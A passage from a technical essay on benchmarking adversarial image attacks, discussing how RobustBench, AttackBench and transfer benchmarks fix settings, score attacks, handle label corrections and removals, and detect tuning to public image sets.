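*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks defences rather than attacks. It lists more than 120 models by how well they withstand a fixed attack, AutoAttack at a set budget. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ranks attacks that have full access to the model. The benchmarks by Li and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues rank transfer attacks.

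| Benchmark | Images | Main settings fixed | Main gap for comparing attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues | Standard test collections, including CIFAR-10 | Attack suite and budget | Built to compare defences |
| Cinà and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Cap on model queries | Covers only attacks that use the model's own gradient |
| Li and colleagues | 5,000 ImageNet validation images that all the attacked models classify correctly | Budget of 8, 100 steps | New models may misread some of the images |
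| Wang and colleagues | The 1,000 public images from 2017, resized to 224 pixels | Budget of 16; 10 steps untargeted, 300 targeted | Computation per step varies |

All four rely on the labels that came with their images, and none grades the images by how hard they are for people to recognize. Their settings are much better controlled than those of most individual papers, but a reader cannot tell whether an attack's successes come from clear photographs or doubtful ones.

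The transfer benchmarks differ in how much wrong labels can affect them. Li and colleagues' filter removes wrong labels, except those that all the models have learned. They report accuracy after the attack instead of a success rate so that others can add models later. Separating a new model's ordinary errors from the effect of the attack would also require the model's answers on the unattacked images.

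Cinà and colleagues concentrate on problems in the attack software. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found five programming errors, and also that different versions of the same attack could give significantly different results. Their software counts every query to the model, stops an attack that reaches the query limit, and saves the best attacked image so far. Many attack programs return the last image instead, which may be worse.

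Their score, called local optimality, compares the change each attack needs with the smallest change that any attack found for the same image. For images that the model classifies correctly, it works out as

local optimality = Σ (ε₀ − dᵢ) / Σ (ε₀ − dᵢ*)

where dᵢ is the change the attack needed on image i, dᵢ* is the smallest change any attack needed, and ε₀ is the largest of those smallest changes. An attack that needs more than ε₀ gets zero for that image. Suppose the best known changes for three images are 2, 4 and 10, and one attack needs 2, 7 and 12. Its score is (8 + 3 + 0) / (8 + 6 + 0), or 0.79.

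If a new attack then fools the model on the first image with a change of 1, the older attack's score falls to 11/15, or 0.73, even though the older attack itself has not changed. Cinà and colleagues can update every score without rerunning any attacks because they store the result for each image under a code calculated from its pixels. Scores should therefore be quoted with their dates.

The other concern is that researchers design their methods around a fixed benchmark. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks designed for particular defences, especially where AutoAttack seems to have overestimated a defence's robustness. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* objects that at a budget of 8, even simple detectors identify nearly all of AutoAttack's images. That criticism concerns whether an attack would escape detection, not whether people can still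 recognise the subject.

### Versions, corrections and removals

Researchers may resize the images in a test set, so a name like "the 2017 images" doesn't identify it exactly. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, lets researchers confirm that they have the same file, because changing a single pixel changes the code. Publishing one checksum for the file and another for its pixel values is worthwhile, since saving a PNG again can change the file but leave the picture identical.

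Labels will need corrections after release. Volkov and colleagues are still checking their ReImageNet annotations, though they expect only minor changes. Their new labels raised accuracy by up to 1.2 points for ordinary classifiers and by 5 to 6 points for vision-language models. A correction can therefore change one model's eligible images much more than another's.

A version number and a log show what each correction means for earlier results. These entries are invented:

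| Version | Change | Action on earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First release, 1,550 images | None |
| 1.1 | "Settee" joins the accepted answers for one cat picture | Rescore the stored answers |
| 1.2 | One truth label changes from "wolf" to "dog" | Rerun attacks that used the label |
| 1.3 | One image gets a new target, because the old one was in the background | Rerun targeted attacks on that image |
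| 2.0 | Four images leave the set and four from the reserve replace them | Rescore on the 1,546 shared images, then attack the new four |

Rescoring is enough when only the accepted answers change, but not when the truth label changes and the attack used that label. The panda method, for example, pushes the model away from the truth label, so if an image was wrongly labelled "wolf", the attack pushed the model away from the wrong answer.

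Small corrections can change a ranking. Suppose attack E succeeds on 400 of 800 eligible images and attack F on 390. A review then finds that 25 of the answers counted as wrong for E correctly described the image, compared with 5 for F. E's success rate falls to 46.9% and F's to 48.1%, which puts F ahead. Reviewers could not have made this correction if the teams had published only their totals.

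Some photographs will have to be removed, perhaps because a copyright owner withdraws permission or a person in the picture asks. The builder should then delete the clean file and ask researchers to delete their attacked copies, which still show the same scene recognisably. The log can keep the image's number, tier and past results as long as the stored answers do not identify anyone.

Unrecorded image losses are worse than recorded ones. If a set consists of web addresses and 30 of its 1,000 photographs have disappeared, an attack that scored 60% on the full set could score from 58.8% to 61.9% on the remaining 970. Teams that downloaded the images in different years would also have different sets under the same name.

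### Secret images and signs of tuning

Researchers can fit an attack to a public set without meaning to. They try several settings, keep the one that scores best, and publish. Others build on that version and do the same. Some of the improvement is then specific to those photographs and will not carry over to new ones.

Keeping part of the image set secret guards against this. In a 2017 competition, entrants submitted programs instead of results, and Kurakin and colleagues ran them on the secret images in isolated containers. The organisers also forced every attacked image back within its perturbation budget, so a program could not gain by exceeding it.

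A builder can do the same by drawing the public and secret portions at random from each tier. Someone then has to pay to run other people's code for years. Each score also reveals a little about the secret images, so the builder should limit how often a team can submit. Testing a commercial model means sending the images to the company, after which they are no longer fully secret, so the builder should replace them from time to time.

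Without a secret portion, the best sign that a new attack was tuned to the public images is that its score drops more than older attacks' scores do on fresh images. Suppose an attack from 2014, which nobody could have tuned to the 2017 images, scores 40% on both the public set and a new one collected by the same rules. If a 2026 attack scores 80% on the public set and 70% on the new one, tuning is a likely explanation. If both attacks score lower on the new set, its photographs may be harder to attack.

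Zhao and colleagues provide data for a limited version of this test. They ran their main comparison on 100 pairs from the 2017 collection and repeated it on 1,000. These are average success rates over the same five commercial models:

| Attack | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 | 78.0% | 70.2% | −7.8 points |
| FOA-Attack | 60.0% | 52.4% | −7.6 points |
| M-Attack | 57.4% | 49.0% | −8.4 points |
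| AnyAttack | 30.4% | 28.0% | −2.4 points |

M-Attack-V2 fell by nearly 8 points, but two rivals fell by about as much, and its lead over M-Attack hardly changed. This suggests that tuning wasn't the main cause, even though its developers apparently chose its settings on the 100 pairs. The three attacks work in similar ways, so those pairs may have been easier for attacks of that kind. Chance could also account for much of the change in a sample of this size.

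The test cannot show whether the whole field has tuned its attacks to the 2017 images, because all the clean photographs came from that collection. No published study seems to have settled this, although researchers have used the 1,000 public images for nine years. The 5,000 images kept secret during the contest would be a natural comparison, since the organisers collected and labelled both groups in the same way. The ImageNetV2 results are mildly reassuring, since selection noise explained most of the drop in accuracy there.

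A set can also become less useful because attacks become too strong for it. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, an untargeted attack called OPS, computed on ResNet-50, scored between 90.6% and 98.8% on the seven other ordinary classifiers, which leaves little room to measure an improvement. But the best targeted attack on average, L2T, scored below 3% against four of the five defences. The photographs can therefore still distinguish between targeted attacks, and a smaller perturbation budget would probably make them useful again for untargeted ones.

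A builder should change the attack budget or the models before replacing the images. Retiring the set makes sense when the attacks rank differently on new photographs, when removals have left a difficulty tier empty, or when developers have trained the tested models on the set's labels. The old files and results should stay available where their licences allow, because later researchers will need them to interpret published success rates.
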